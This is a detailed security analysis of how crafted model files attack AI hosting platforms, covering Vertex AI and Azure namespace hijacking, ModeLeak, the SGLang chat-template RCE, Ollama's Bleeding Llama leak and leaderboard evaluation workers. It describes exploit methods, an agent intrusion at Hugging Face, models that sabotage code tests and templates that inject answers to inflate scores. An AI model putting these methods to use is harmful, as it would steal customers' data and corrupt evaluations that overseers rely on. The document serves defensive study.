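A provider that doesn't publish details of its isolation may still isolate models well. It may share those details with customers under contract, or withhold them to avoid helping attackers. Several of these providers also cite security certifications such as SOC 2. An auditor's certificate is evidence that a company follows its stated controls, but a customer can't tell from it whether a model's container can reach the metadata service or a queue of other people's prompts.

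Baseten's network rules are important because a Kubernetes namespace mainly organises resources and permissions, and doesn't block network traffic by itself. These rules can stop a pod from reaching the metadata service or another customer's pods. They would not have solved the problem exposed by the 2024 attack on Replicate, because Kubernetes applies them to whole pods and Replicate's containers shared one. Minimal privileges would have helped there if they excluded the right to capture traffic.

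Baseten also has an outside company deploy malicious models in a copy of its production environment, which is close to what Wiz did and a better test than a list of controls. For customers in single-tenant environments, Baseten can remove direct internet access from their models on request and limit outgoing traffic to an approved list.

Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* recommends a stricter arrangement for companies that serve several customers from one cluster, adding dedicated groups of nodes and a different encryption key for each customer's stored data to namespaces and network rules. Dedicated nodes cost more because one customer's idle GPU can't serve another. Modal, another host for customers' code, goes further than containers alone and advertises virtual machines and gVisor for isolation.

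A customer may also depend on a company it has no direct contract with. Hugging Face's newer Inference Providers service passes requests to outside companies, and Hugging Face refers users to each company's own policy for details of how it handles data. A Microsoft preview service lets customers import their own weights through its Foundry platform and run them on Fireworks AI's deployments.

Tests from 2026 suggest that the weaknesses Wiz found are still common one level below these services, among companies that rent out GPUs. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) examined clusters from 25 such companies between April and July. At some of them, they could read other customers' data, including data on inference endpoints that were serving the public. The causes included node-management software reachable from the internet and missing network rules. They tested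 rented machines rather than uploaded models, so the results don't show that a crafted model would have got as far. But a customer's model that runs code starts from a similar position, inside the cluster, where it can try to reach other machines over the network.

Nanos and colleagues found that a well-known inference provider was also renting space on one badly configured cluster. The provider's customers could have had their prompts exposed by a GPU company they had never heard of. As at Replicate, they could also have received altered answers, which is now more dangerous because coding agents may run commands that appear in a model's output. Nanos and colleagues demonstrated the attack between two of their own accounts and reported it. The GPU company took a few months and several reminders to contain the flaw, compared with a day at Replicate.

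## Vertex AI and Azure AI Foundry: models deployed inside a customer's account

Many companies run models in their own accounts with a large cloud provider. Google's platform for this is Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Microsoft's is Azure AI Foundry, now called Microsoft Foundry. The customer picks a model from a catalogue, and the platform loads it and gives it an endpoint, an address where the customer's programs can send inputs. Both catalogues offer many models from Hugging Face.

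A malicious model can do serious damage here without cross-tenant access, because the same account often holds the customer's training data and the models the customer has fine-tuned (trained further) on it. Most of the public evidence about this danger comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products to defend against it.

### Taking over an abandoned name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and its name, as in `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. A program that loads the model usually gives only this identifier and receives whatever files the repository holds at the time.

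*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) found that Hugging Face lets anyone register an author's name after the author deletes the account. The new owner can then create a repository with the old model's name and upload different files. Programs that still request the old model will receive the new files.

If the author deletes the account, requests for the model fail until somebody registers the name again, which gives users some warning. Users get no warning if the author first transfers the model to another account, as might happen when one company buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working. If the author later deletes the old account, an attacker can register its name and upload a model under the old identifier. According to SC Media, the redirect then stops and users receive the attacker's model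 without any interruption.

### What the researchers reached

Vertex AI's catalogue puts a green tick beside each Hugging Face model that Google has verified as deployable. Saraf and Balassiano compared the catalogue with Hugging Face and found several ticked models whose author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that would give them a remote command line. When they deployed the model from the catalogue, Vertex AI fetched their version.

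The tick meant that a model would work on Vertex AI, not that it was safe. It was attached to a model's name rather than to particular files, so it stayed when the files changed.

Saraf and Balassiano gained access to the container that served the model, and they describe that container as having "a limited scope" within Google's cloud. They repeated the attack on Azure AI Foundry with another abandoned name and obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They call this an initial access point into the customer's Azure environment. They don't report reading any other data on either platform, and they removed the malicious code after each test.

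They also found several models with abandoned names on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and references to such names in thousands of open-source projects. Some projects used an abandoned name as a default setting, so a user could download an attacker's model without typing its name.

### How the companies responded

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. An attacker who registers a name within hours of its release may still evade this check, because the next scan will find an account with the expected name. Google could prevent this by recording which commit it verified and refusing to deploy any other.

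Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no specific fix by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed.

Hugging Face could remove most of the risk by not releasing the names of deleted accounts. Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms* quotes Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the software-security company Sonatype, who calls the attack "repo-jacking by another name". Calpouzos notes that some software registries already use placeholder packages to keep attackers from taking freed names. The drawback for Hugging Face would be small, since a newcomer who wanted an abandoned name would only have to choose another.

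Microsoft has since added a collection to its catalogue that supplies these models more safely, though not necessarily because of Unit 42's work. According to a July article by Hugging Face (2026), Microsoft downloads each model's weights from Hugging Face once, checks them against the published model card and stores them on Azure. A later change of ownership on Hugging Face therefore can't affect what a customer deploys. The collection accepts only safetensors weights, and Microsoft excludes models that need outside Python code unless it has reviewed that code.

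The collection was still in preview in July, and Microsoft has also used other methods to deliver models from its catalogue. For gated models, which users need permission to download, Microsoft says it checks the customer's Hugging Face token, then downloads the model to the customer's endpoint. Unless Microsoft also fixes the version, what gets deployed still depends on who controls the model's name on Hugging Face at the time of download.

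Customers who load models with their own code can pin each model to a particular commit, as Saraf and Balassiano recommend. Hugging Face stores models with Git, a version-control system that computes a commit's identifier from its contents. An attacker who takes over the name can't put different files under the old identifier, so a program that asks for the pinned commit will fail rather than load the attacker's model. The researchers also suggest keeping a checked copy in storage the customer controls, which still works after the author leaves.

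### ModeLeak: one model copies the others

How much an attacker gains from a malicious model depends on the permissions the platform gives it. Balassiano and Ofir Shaty had studied this on Vertex AI, and The Hacker News (2024) reported their findings that November.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes two flaws, and the more important one for model files let a deployed model copy the customer's other models. In Google Cloud, a project is a set of resources that a customer manages together. Vertex AI runs a project's deployed models in a separate "tenant project", which Google owns and dedicates to that customer project. The models are therefore separate from other customers' models, but they share the tenant project.

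The researchers exported a harmless model of their own from Vertex AI. The exported files included a settings file that named the container image for running the model. The researchers replaced this image with one that opened a remote command line, then imported and deployed the model. As at Replicate, the attack didn't need a malicious pickle.

Their code ran under a Google Cloud service account called `custom-online-prediction`. Its permissions were read-only, and the researchers failed when they tried to create, change or delete anything in the Kubernetes cluster. But they could still do the following:

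- list the three Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project and obtain credentials for looking inside them
- find and download the container images of the project's other deployed models
- list and copy the storage buckets (named stores of files) that held those models' weights.

The buckets also held the adapters for the project's fine-tuned language models. A malicious model could copy these adapters, which their owner couldn't ordinarily download because Google didn't let customers export the fine-tuned models.

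Read-only access is more serious here than in many other systems, because a company that has spent heavily on fine-tuning a model mainly needs to stop other people from reading its weights. An adapter can also reveal something about the private data used to train it.

The researchers ran the whole test in their own project, so they took nothing from a real customer. They imagined a data scientist importing a poisoned model from a public repository. Because the test relied on a substituted container image, the data scientist would have had to accept the attacker's image as well as the model. Taking over an abandoned name is a more plausible attack, because the customer only has to choose a familiar model from the catalogue.

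The other flaw was in custom jobs, which run a customer's code to train or tune a model. Google ran these jobs under a service agent, an account that Google creates so its services can work with a customer's resources. The agent could read and write every storage bucket in the customer's project and access every table in BigQuery, Google's database for large datasets. The researchers obtained the agent's credentials from the metadata service. A user with permission only to create custom jobs could therefore reach nearly all of the project's data.

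### What Google changed

According to SC Media, Google fixed both flaws. Unit 42 gives no details, except that the fixes eliminated "these specific issues".

A later study suggests that Google did not fully separate a project's models from each other. In *Pickle in the Middle*, Hadad (2026) obtained credentials for an account also called `custom-online-prediction`. These credentials still gave access to storage buckets belonging to other deployments in the same tenant project, and Hadad read a complete model with its trained weights. This closely resembles the last step of ModeLeak. The credentials also gave permission to list the datasets and table names in the customer's BigQuery, though Hadad doesn't report reading the tables themselves.

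Hadad exploited another unclaimed name. Google's Python toolkit for Vertex AI uploaded models to a storage bucket whose default name an outsider could predict, and it didn't check who owned the bucket. Hadad created the bucket first, from an unrelated Google Cloud project, and replaced an uploaded model with a malicious pickle before Vertex AI read it. Vertex AI took about 2.5 seconds to read the file, and Hadad's automated replacement took about 1.5 seconds. The attack worked only if the customer hadn't chosen a bucket and the default one didn't exist yet.

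Google fixed the toolkit in March and April 2026 by adding a random part to the bucket's name and checking its owner. These changes block Hadad's way in, but they don't reduce what the account can read. An attacker who gets a malicious model into the project by some other route, such as an abandoned name, might still be able to copy the project's other models.

Google Cloud tells developers that the default account can read the deployed model's files, and that they shouldn't rely on it having any other permissions. This advice is useful to application developers, but it doesn't rule out the account having other permissions.

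### Who is responsible

Both providers divide responsibility with their customers. Google Cloud accepts responsibility for the infrastructure and the platform, including the platform's access controls. Customers are responsible for controlling access to their data and securing the applications they run.

Google and the customer each control part of a deployed model's identity. Google creates the default account, and customers can't change its permissions. They can replace it with their own service account, which Google recommends to customers who want a model or job to have less access. The model can reach whatever that account can reach, so the replacement helps only if the customer gives it few permissions. Even with a custom account, Vertex AI still uses Google's service agent to access storage and BigQuery when a customer runs a model on a large batch of stored data.

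In 2026 Google defended some of its broad defaults on similar grounds. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined a Vertex AI feature that runs Ray, a tool for spreading AI work across many machines. A user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a command line with full control of the cluster's main machine. The user could then obtain credentials for the same service agent that ran custom jobs in ModeLeak, and use them to read and write the customer's stored data. Google replied that the feature was "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team.

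In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar problem with AI agents on Vertex AI. An agent's default identity could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses and advised customers to supply their own.

Broad defaults let a customer's training job find its data without a long setup. But, as with HDF5's external storage, customers can't be expected to change a default they have never heard of.

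Microsoft puts more weight on the choice of model. In its guidance on securing models in Azure AI Foundry, it describes models as "just software" running in virtual machines and says Azure doesn't assume they are safe. Microsoft scans its "highest-visibility models" for malware and tampering and notes the scans on their model cards. But it warns that no scan catches everything, and that an organization's trust in a model should depend above all on its trust in the provider.

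This is reasonable advice for most software, but it fails when someone has taken over the provider's name. The customer may have good reason to trust the original author and no way to tell from the catalogue that the author has left. Microsoft chose to list the model and fetch it by name, so it was in a much better position to notice the change.

Microsoft also promises that models stay isolated within the customer's own part of Azure. That protects other customers, but not the rest of the same customer's data. The permissions attached to a malicious model's endpoint partly determine how much of that data it can reach. For example, Microsoft tells customers to give the endpoint's identity a role if the model's container needs to read stored files. A malicious model can do much more harm if the customer grants that role for a whole storage account rather than for the one folder the model needs.

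It is fairest to hold each side responsible for what it can see and change. Customers choose which models to deploy and which permissions to add. Only Google can limit what its default account can read inside a tenant project that Google owns, so ModeLeak was mainly Google's fault, even if a customer had been careless about the model. Responsibility for abandoned names lies mostly with Hugging Face, which releases them, and with catalogues that keep offering models under them.

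Customers can limit the damage themselves. Unit 42 advises them to let very few people deploy models in a project that contains sensitive ones, and to keep testing separate from production. On Vertex AI, a separate project is particularly useful because it gets its own tenant project. An untrusted model deployed there would have no sensitive models to copy, as long as the customer doesn't give it access to the main project's data.

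## SGLang and Ollama: GGUF files that attack the server

Most of the malicious models that researchers deployed on shared and cloud services were pickles or containers, both of which can carry code. GGUF files can't name a function for the loader to call, but in 2026 researchers showed that crafted ones could be used against SGLang and Ollama, two popular programs for running language models. An operator who refused pickles and containers and accepted only GGUF files could therefore still be attacked.

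### A chat template that ran commands

SGLang is an open-source program for serving models to many users at once. It also supports reranking, in which a model scores how relevant each document in a set is to a query. Other programs request reranking through the server address `/v1/rerank`.

SGLang arranged the query and documents in the model's input format by filling in the chat template that came with the model. It used Jinja's ordinary environment, which doesn't restrict what a template can access, so a template inside a GGUF file could run any Python code with the server's permissions. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published the problem as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026.

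The Hacker News (2026) credits Stuart Beck with the discovery and describes how the attack works. The file's template has to include a phrase that SGLang associates with the Qwen3 family of reranking models, because only those models go through the vulnerable code. Once someone loads the file, an ordinary reranking request from a legitimate user can trigger the attack, so the attacker doesn't need to be able to reach the server.

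As with the altered GPT-2 on Hugging Face, a few test messages would probably reveal nothing, because chat requests don't use the reranking code.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) includes a CISA severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score assumes that the attack requires no action by a user, which is about right for a service that automatically loads customers' uploads. It seems too high for a company that chooses its own models, since someone there would have to pick the attacker's file. The 7.8 score for llama.cpp's 4-megabyte bug is too low for a service that loads uploads automatically.

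SGLang's maintainers didn't respond to CERT/CC before publication, and CISA noted on the same day that exploit code existed. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*, the project merged a fix on 29 April and has included it since version 0.5.11. Wiz also points to "Llama Drama", a 2024 flaw of the same type in a Python package for using llama.cpp, so the danger of filling in a model's template without restrictions had been public for about two years.

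### What a sandboxed template can't do

SGLang fixed the vulnerability by using Jinja's sandboxed environment, which checks each lookup in the chain that template injection relies on. It blocks attributes whose names begin with an underscore, which include most of Python's internal attributes, and some others known to be dangerous. It also refuses to call functions that a developer has marked as unsafe. `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`, the version CERT/CC recommended, also stops a template from changing the lists and dictionaries the program passes to it. Loops, conditions and ordinary text handling still work, so most legitimate templates need no changes.

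The sandbox is only a filter inside the server's own process. If an attacker finds a lookup that the filter misses, the code runs with the server's permissions. A template can also waste memory or processor time without breaking the sandbox's rules. It still controls the text that the model receives, so it can insert hidden instructions like those in the GGUF malware on Hugging Face.

Switching to safetensors would probably not have prevented this attack. A repository with safetensors weights usually supplies its chat template in a separate text file, and SGLang would have had to render that template too.

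SGLang could also load unsafe pickle data. On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more flaws in the program, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in. In one, SGLang could fall back to PyTorch's unrestricted loader for `.bin` files when it updated a model's weights from a Hugging Face repository. Another let attackers bypass its restricted pickle reader, which relied on an incomplete list of forbidden functions. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in the Hub's scanners. None of the six flaws had a patch at the time, although the maintainers had started to replace pickle in parts of the program.

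### How Ollama's quantiser read too far

Ollama lets people download and run language models on their own machines, and some companies use it as a shared server for their staff. A client can upload a GGUF file and ask the server to quantise the weights while building a model from it.

*Bleeding Llama* (2026), by the data-security vendor Cyera, describes a flaw in that last step, now listed as CVE-2026-7482. Each tensor in a GGUF file has a declared shape, such as 3 × 3 × 3 for a tensor with 27 elements. Ollama multiplied the dimensions to decide how many numbers to read, but it didn't check that the file contained that many.

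Suppose a file declares a tensor of 1,000,000 two-byte numbers but supplies only 1,000 of them. The tensor's buffer then contains 2,000 bytes, but the conversion loop tries to read 2,000,000. The other 1,998,000 bytes come from whatever the process has stored next to the buffer.

An overflow check would not have caught this flaw, because the multiplication gives the right answer for a false shape. In the overflows in llama.cpp's parser, by contrast, the result wraps around.

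Ollama is mostly written in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of an array. Ollama's developers had bypassed that protection here with Go's `unsafe` package, which gives direct access to memory.

Ollama treated the extra bytes as weights, converted them and saved them in a new model file. Most quantisation discards some precision, which would garble stolen text, but the attacker could choose a target format that preserves everything. The attacker could then have Ollama upload the new model to a server of their choice, because Ollama accepted a web address as part of a model's name. The attack took three requests, to upload the file, create the model and send it away, none of which required a password. As with the HDF5 file at Hugging Face, the secrets left the server through one of its normal functions.

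Cyera demonstrated the attack on a server where three users were chatting with a model. The stolen file contained users' prompts, system prompts (an operator's standing instructions to a model) and the server's environment variables. If people connect coding agents to Ollama, its memory may also contain source code and command output.

Cyera claims that an attacker can extract the "entire" memory of the process, but the file in its demonstration declared only a million elements, or about 2 megabytes at two bytes each. An attacker can repeat the request, but the data returned each time depends on what is next to the buffer.

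### Exposed servers and downloaded files

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are reachable from the internet, but doesn't say how many of them ran a vulnerable version. Cyera also says that Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) disagrees, saying that Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but that many operators change the setting. If OSV is right, a stranger can't directly attack someone who installed Ollama on a laptop and left the settings alone.

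To exploit Bleeding Llama, an attacker needs access to the server's interface. If somebody downloaded the crafted file and quantised it at home, parts of their computer's memory would end up in the new model, but the attacker would get nothing unless that person published it. A conversion service with the same flaw would be more exposed because it would return the new file to the attacker. That file could contain data from any customer whose data was in the same process.

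The SGLang attack needs only an operator who loads a downloaded file and a user who asks for reranking. The attacker can send that request more easily if the server is exposed, but the attack can succeed even if it isn't.

NVD's *CVE-2026-65315* describes a GGUF file of less than a kilobyte that crashes the Ollama server. The file declares enormous lengths and counts, and the server crashes when it tries to reserve memory for them. An attacker could upload the file to an exposed server, or publish it and wait for somebody to download it through Ollama. OSV's *CVE-2025-66960* (2026) describes an earlier crash caused by a text length that Ollama read from a GGUF file.

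### A fix without a warning

Cyera reported Bleeding Llama to Ollama on 2 February 2026. According to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), Ollama released the fix on 25 February in version 0.17.1. Ollama left Cyera to obtain a CVE number, the public identifier that many companies use to decide which updates are urgent. Cyera applied to MITRE, got no result in almost two months and turned to another organisation. The public CVE record appeared on 1 May, 65 days after the fix.

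Meanwhile, another researcher, Jeremy Brown, had used AI to help find what appears to be the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), published on 22 April, lists it as CVE-2026-5757 and says that CERT/CC couldn't reach Ollama and that no patch was available. If the two flaws are the same, the patch had been out for eight weeks, and an operator who read the notice that day wouldn't have learned which version fixed the flaw.

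Cyera had warned Ollama in February that users might put off an update not labeled as a security fix. Attackers depend less on such labels, because Ollama's source code is public and they can look for changes that add a missing check.

### From a crafted file to running code

The SGLang flaw allows code execution without corrupting memory. The best public evidence that a model file can take over a server by corrupting its memory is Gerste's *Ollama Remote Code Execution*, which describes a flaw in Ollama versions before 0.7.0. Gerste works for Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools.

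Some models that handle images treat certain layers as "intermediate", and their files list those layers by number. Ollama reserved one bit of memory for each layer and set the bit for every number on the list. It didn't check that the numbers were within range, so a number that was too large set a bit outside the reserved memory.

This let Gerste change bits only from zero to one. Gerste could reach a table of function addresses in which several entries were all zeros, and could write any address into one of those entries by setting the right bits. Ollama called that address when the model ran. Gerste then strung together fragments of Ollama's own code so that the program passed the text of later prompts to the operating system as commands.

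The full attack worked only on a copy of Ollama that Gerste had built without address randomization. Official releases load the program at an unpredictable address, so an attacker wouldn't know which address to write. Ollama also starts a separate process for each model, and that process reads the model file almost immediately, which leaves little chance to learn the address beforehand. Gerste thinks there is another way to attack official releases but didn't build such an attack. Bleeding Llama probably wouldn't have revealed the address, because it leaks memory from the main server rather than from the process that runs the model.

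Ollama's developers had already removed the vulnerable code when Gerste reported it in May 2025. They had rewritten that part of the program in Go and released the new version two days earlier.

Another team found a flaw in Ollama while preparing for Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest held the same month. Ollama copied text from a model file into a fixed amount of memory without checking the text's length. The team's Black Hat slides call this a "clean path to RCE", or remote code execution, but Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite two weeks before the contest. Gerste had found what looks like the same flaw and set it aside because the memory it overwrote didn't seem useful to an attacker. If it was the same flaw, two skilled teams disagreed about whether it was dangerous, so one researcher's view that an overflow is harmless gives operators little assurance.

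In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report ten flaws in llama.cpp, including one that lets an attacker run code in its sample Android app. That attack relies on the app freeing memory that another part of it is still using, not on a crafted model file. A related flaw affects llama.cpp's own web server if the operator has set it to unload idle models. In about one attempt in 100, Tokarev and Itach could make the server read from an address they had chosen. Running code on the server would have taken considerably more work.

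| Flaw | What triggers it | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang's chat template (Wiz) | A loaded GGUF file, then a reranking request | Commands on a live test server |
| Ollama before 0.7.0 (Gerste) | A loaded model file, then prompts | Commands, on a build without randomised program addresses |
| Bleeding Llama (Cyera) | An uploaded GGUF file, then requests to convert and send it | A leak of prompts and environment variables |
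| llama.cpp's Android sample (Tokarev and Itach) | Freeing memory still in use | Code execution in the app |
| llama.cpp's web server (Tokarev and Itach) | Well-timed requests | A read from a chosen address |

Many other reports show only a crash or describe what might be possible. oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026), posted to a mailing list in May, rates a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF parser "critical", although the overflow it describes occurs only on 32-bit systems. The advisory also reports that the Python GGUF reader that conversion tools use doesn't limit a tensor's number of dimensions, so a file can make it try to read about 32 gigabytes. This could exhaust a worker's memory but isn't code execution.

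The consequences also depend on what the program does after the error. Oligo Security's *More Models, More ProbLLMs* lists a 2024 flaw that made Ollama read past the end of a buffer and crash. In Bleeding Llama, Ollama also read past the end of a buffer, but it saved what it had read and would send it to anyone who asked.

None of these reports describes an attacker using a crafted GGUF file against a hosted service. Wiz found no confirmed link between the SGLang flaw and any known attacker. The closest public case is the July breach at Hugging Face, where an agent used an HDF5 dataset to read a small amount of out-of-bounds memory from a production worker. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because a failed attempt may look like a damaged upload and a successful leak may leave behind only an odd model file.

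### What the maintainers say about untrusted files

llama.cpp's *Security Policy* tells users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, such as a container or virtual machine. If several models share memory, the operator is responsible for keeping them away from each other's data. The policy also advises against using llama.cpp's own web server on an untrusted network, which rules out the simplest way to build a public service with it.

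The maintainers don't count the risks covered by this advice as vulnerabilities, and they exclude bugs that only crash the server. *security* (ngxson, 2026), a change merged in January, narrowed the definition of a vulnerability. But the policy still accepts reports about the code that parses GGUF files, so it isn't entirely clear how the maintainers would classify a file that corrupts memory. They have fixed several such bugs.

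Volunteers maintain llama.cpp and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. The project closed several of Tokarev and Itach's reports without a fix, and five of the ten flaws remained on 1 June 2026, so the researchers published their own patches.

In *Security*, Ollama promises to address vulnerabilities and encourages users to follow good practices, such as updating regularly. That advice would have protected anyone who followed it in February. It works less well for companies that test each update before installing it and prioritize updates marked as security fixes.

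llama.cpp's policy clearly leaves isolation to the companies that build services on it, which seems fair for volunteers who give their software away. But an operator could follow the advice and still be exposed to a flaw like Bleeding Llama. A container around the whole Ollama server would protect the rest of the machine, but not other users' prompts, which are in the container with the parser. To protect those, an operator would have to quantise each upload in a separate process that holds no other customer's data.

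## Leaderboards that download and run submitted models

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tests. Some leaderboards publish scores that developers report, but automatic ones run the tests themselves. A user enters a model's name in a form, and the leaderboard's machines download, load and test the model. A company that runs SGLang or Ollama usually chooses its own models, but an automatic leaderboard loads whatever models strangers submit and runs them on expensive GPUs at no charge.

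The best-known example was Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. It opened in summer 2023 and had tested over 7,500 models by June 2024, when its second version appeared, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*. On 14 March 2025 burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* gives a final total of more than 11,000 models, or about 17 a day.

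### From a form to a score

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the leaderboard as a wrapper around a testing program from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. The submission form, a Hugging Face Space, checked each model and added a request file to a public dataset, which served as the queue. A worker then loaded the model, ran the tests and saved the scores to another dataset for the leaderboard's web page to display.

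The tests ran on the "spare cycles" of Hugging Face's compute cluster, so the cluster also did other work. In a version of the leaderboard's page that mariagrandury corrected in *Fix typos in About and FAQ sections*, Hugging Face described testing every model on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. Each test seems to have used all eight, so two submissions probably didn't share a machine at the same time. They may still have shared a network and storage with the rest of the cluster. Outsiders couldn't easily check, because the program that ran the tests didn't appear to be public.

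Parsing began before a model reached the queue. In *Allow submitting models with remote code*, a contributor found that the form loaded each model's configuration with Transformers and rejected the model if loading failed. The same web application wrote the request files, so it needed a credential for the queue. A flaw in the configuration parser could have exposed that credential even if the attacker never got a job onto the cluster.

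### What the submission rules kept out

According to Hugging Face's *FAQ*, the leaderboard accepted only models that a stable version of Transformers already supported, "to ensure the safety and stability of code executed on our cluster". It refused any model that needed `trust_remote_code`.

When the contributor proposed accepting models based on Falcon, a family of language models that needed remote code at the time, a Hugging Face maintainer replied that staff would have to read every new model's source code to check for malicious code, which would take too long. The contributor suggested a sandbox, which would have made most of that reading unnecessary, but Hugging Face kept the rule. The rule applied only to automatic submissions. Falcon itself was already on the leaderboard, so staff had probably added it manually as an exception.

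The rule closed the easiest route for an attacker and excluded relatively few models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model hubs, at a time when Hugging Face alone hosted about 2.1 million models. But new designs are the most likely to need custom code, and people often visit a leaderboard to see how new designs perform. Other leaderboards made different choices. In *Model cannot be submitted to the LLM-V2 leaderboard*, CombinHorizon complained that Hugging Face had refused a model that scored very highly for its size on a Portuguese leaderboard. The Portuguese leaderboard had presumably agreed to run the model's code.

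Requiring a stable version of Transformers meant that the Python code for building a model had at least been through the library's normal release process. The submitter still supplied the configuration, tokenizer and weights, and the worker had to parse all three. An attacker could have exploited a bug in any of those parsers with a model that followed every rule. The rule also depended on Transformers enforcing its setting for refusing remote code. In 2026, after the leaderboard had closed, a flaw was disclosed that let a model's configuration file enable remote code even when the user had refused it. Mondoo's *CVE 2026 5241* lists model evaluation workers among the systems at risk.

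The FAQ has no rule about weight formats. *Demo leaderboard*, a copy of a template for building similar sites, recommends converting weights to safetensors as good practice, partly because the format is safer. If the Open LLM Leaderboard also left the format up to submitters, a submitted pickle could have run code unless the worker used PyTorch's restricted reader.

Submitters could also choose to have their model tested with its chat template. The worker then rendered a template from an untrusted repository, the same step that left SGLang open to attack.

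Failed attacks might not have stood out, because Hugging Face blamed most failed tests on the submissions, with corrupted files and configuration problems among the main causes. But Hugging Face recorded who submitted each model, and the leaderboard showed which commit it had tested. An investigator would have had an account name and the exact version of the files to start from, although an attacker could have used a throwaway account.

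### The evaluation program

EleutherAI's program, usually called lm-evaluation-harness, is still widely used. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) lists NVIDIA and Cohere among the dozens of organisations that use it internally, so the program's defaults affect many more machines than just the leaderboard's.

Remote code is off by default, and the operator has to add the `--trust_remote_code` option listed in EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* to allow it. The harness can also load models through Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's training software, which has its own `--trust-remote-code` option. One of EleutherAI's examples includes that option in a longer list of settings, so someone who copies the example for another model may not notice that it allows remote code.

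A second option, `--confirm_run_unsafe_code`, applies to tests that ask a model to write a Python program and then run the program to see whether it works. A developer could train a model to write harmful code when it recognises a test question. Scanners and restricted readers wouldn't detect this, because the model's safetensors file would be valid and its repository would contain no code. The harness won't run such tests until the operator confirms that they understand the risk. The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard avoided the problem because none of its six tests, which covered reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, required running code written by a model.

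The harness reads many formats, including Transformers models, GGUF files, NVIDIA's NeMo archives and Megatron-LM checkpoints, and each requires its own parsers. Since December 2025, operators have had to install the software for each type of model separately, which makes it easier to leave out parsers they don't need.

EleutherAI warns that if a GGUF model comes without a separate tokenizer, the program tries to rebuild one from the GGUF file, which "can take hours or even hang indefinitely". A leaderboard that accepted such files without a time limit could lose a worker even if the submitter was careless rather than malicious.

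### Aiming at the answers or the score

A leaderboard's worker usually has access to the test answers and a way to publish scores. An attacker who runs code on the worker could therefore manipulate the submitted model's score instead of targeting other people's data.

The harness loads the model and marks its answers in the same run. Code from a malicious model could read the correct answers from memory or replace the marking function, much as HiddenLayer replaced the size check in Hugging Face's converter. The harness can also use a Hugging Face token and upload results to the Hub when it finishes. If the token can write to the results dataset, the attacker could also change competitors' scores. No documentation shows whether the Open LLM Leaderboard gave its workers such a token.

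A forged score could be hard to spot if it were only a few points too high. The best check is to rerun the tests on a different machine, which Hugging Face made possible by publishing the commands and harness version it used. A file that attacked the first machine might also attack the second, so the rerun would need better isolation than the original.

When a leaderboard's tests are public, training a model on the test questions is an easier way to cheat than using an exploit. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company replaced the leaderboard's original tests in 2024 partly because some developers had fine-tuned models on data that contained questions from two of them, GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

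A submitter could also cheat without escaping Jinja's sandbox, by writing a chat template that checks for a known question and adds the answer to the prompt. The Open LLM Leaderboard published the inputs and outputs of its tests, so anyone reading them should have been able to find any added text. If a leaderboard publishes only final scores, its operators would have to check for this themselves.

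No leaderboard is publicly known to have been compromised through a submitted model file. This may be because dishonest developers had simpler ways to cheat and attackers who wanted data or computing power could find both elsewhere. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the workers were secure, since few outsiders could have noticed a successful attack.

Hidden answers are a more tempting target. According to HiddenLayer's *hugging face agent intrusion analysis*, the intruders in the July 2026 breach attacked Hugging Face on just a guess that it might host such answers. A leaderboard with hidden answers would have given them a similar reason to attack.

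### Contests that run whole programs

Some contests ask entrants to submit a program or a container instead of a model's name. Their organisers can't protect themselves by refusing to run strangers' code, because the entries themselves are code.

TrojAI, a contest run by the US standards institute NIST, takes extensive precautions. Entrants write programs that detect trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. NIST keeps a secret collection of models, some of which contain trojans, and each program estimates the probability that a given model contains one.

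According to NIST's *Submission*, NIST accepts containers only from registered accounts and copies each one into a virtual machine with no network connection. The submitted program can read the secret models but not change them, and it gets a separate disk for temporary files. NIST calculates the score after the program has finished, so the program can't interfere with the scoring while it runs. NIST also suppresses the program's logs during the real test, because an entrant could otherwise have the program print details of the secret models.

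A submitter can still learn a little from the score itself. NIST grades entries by cross-entropy loss, which penalises wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are. If a program gives a probability *p* that a model is poisoned, the penalty is −ln *p* when it is poisoned and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all the models.

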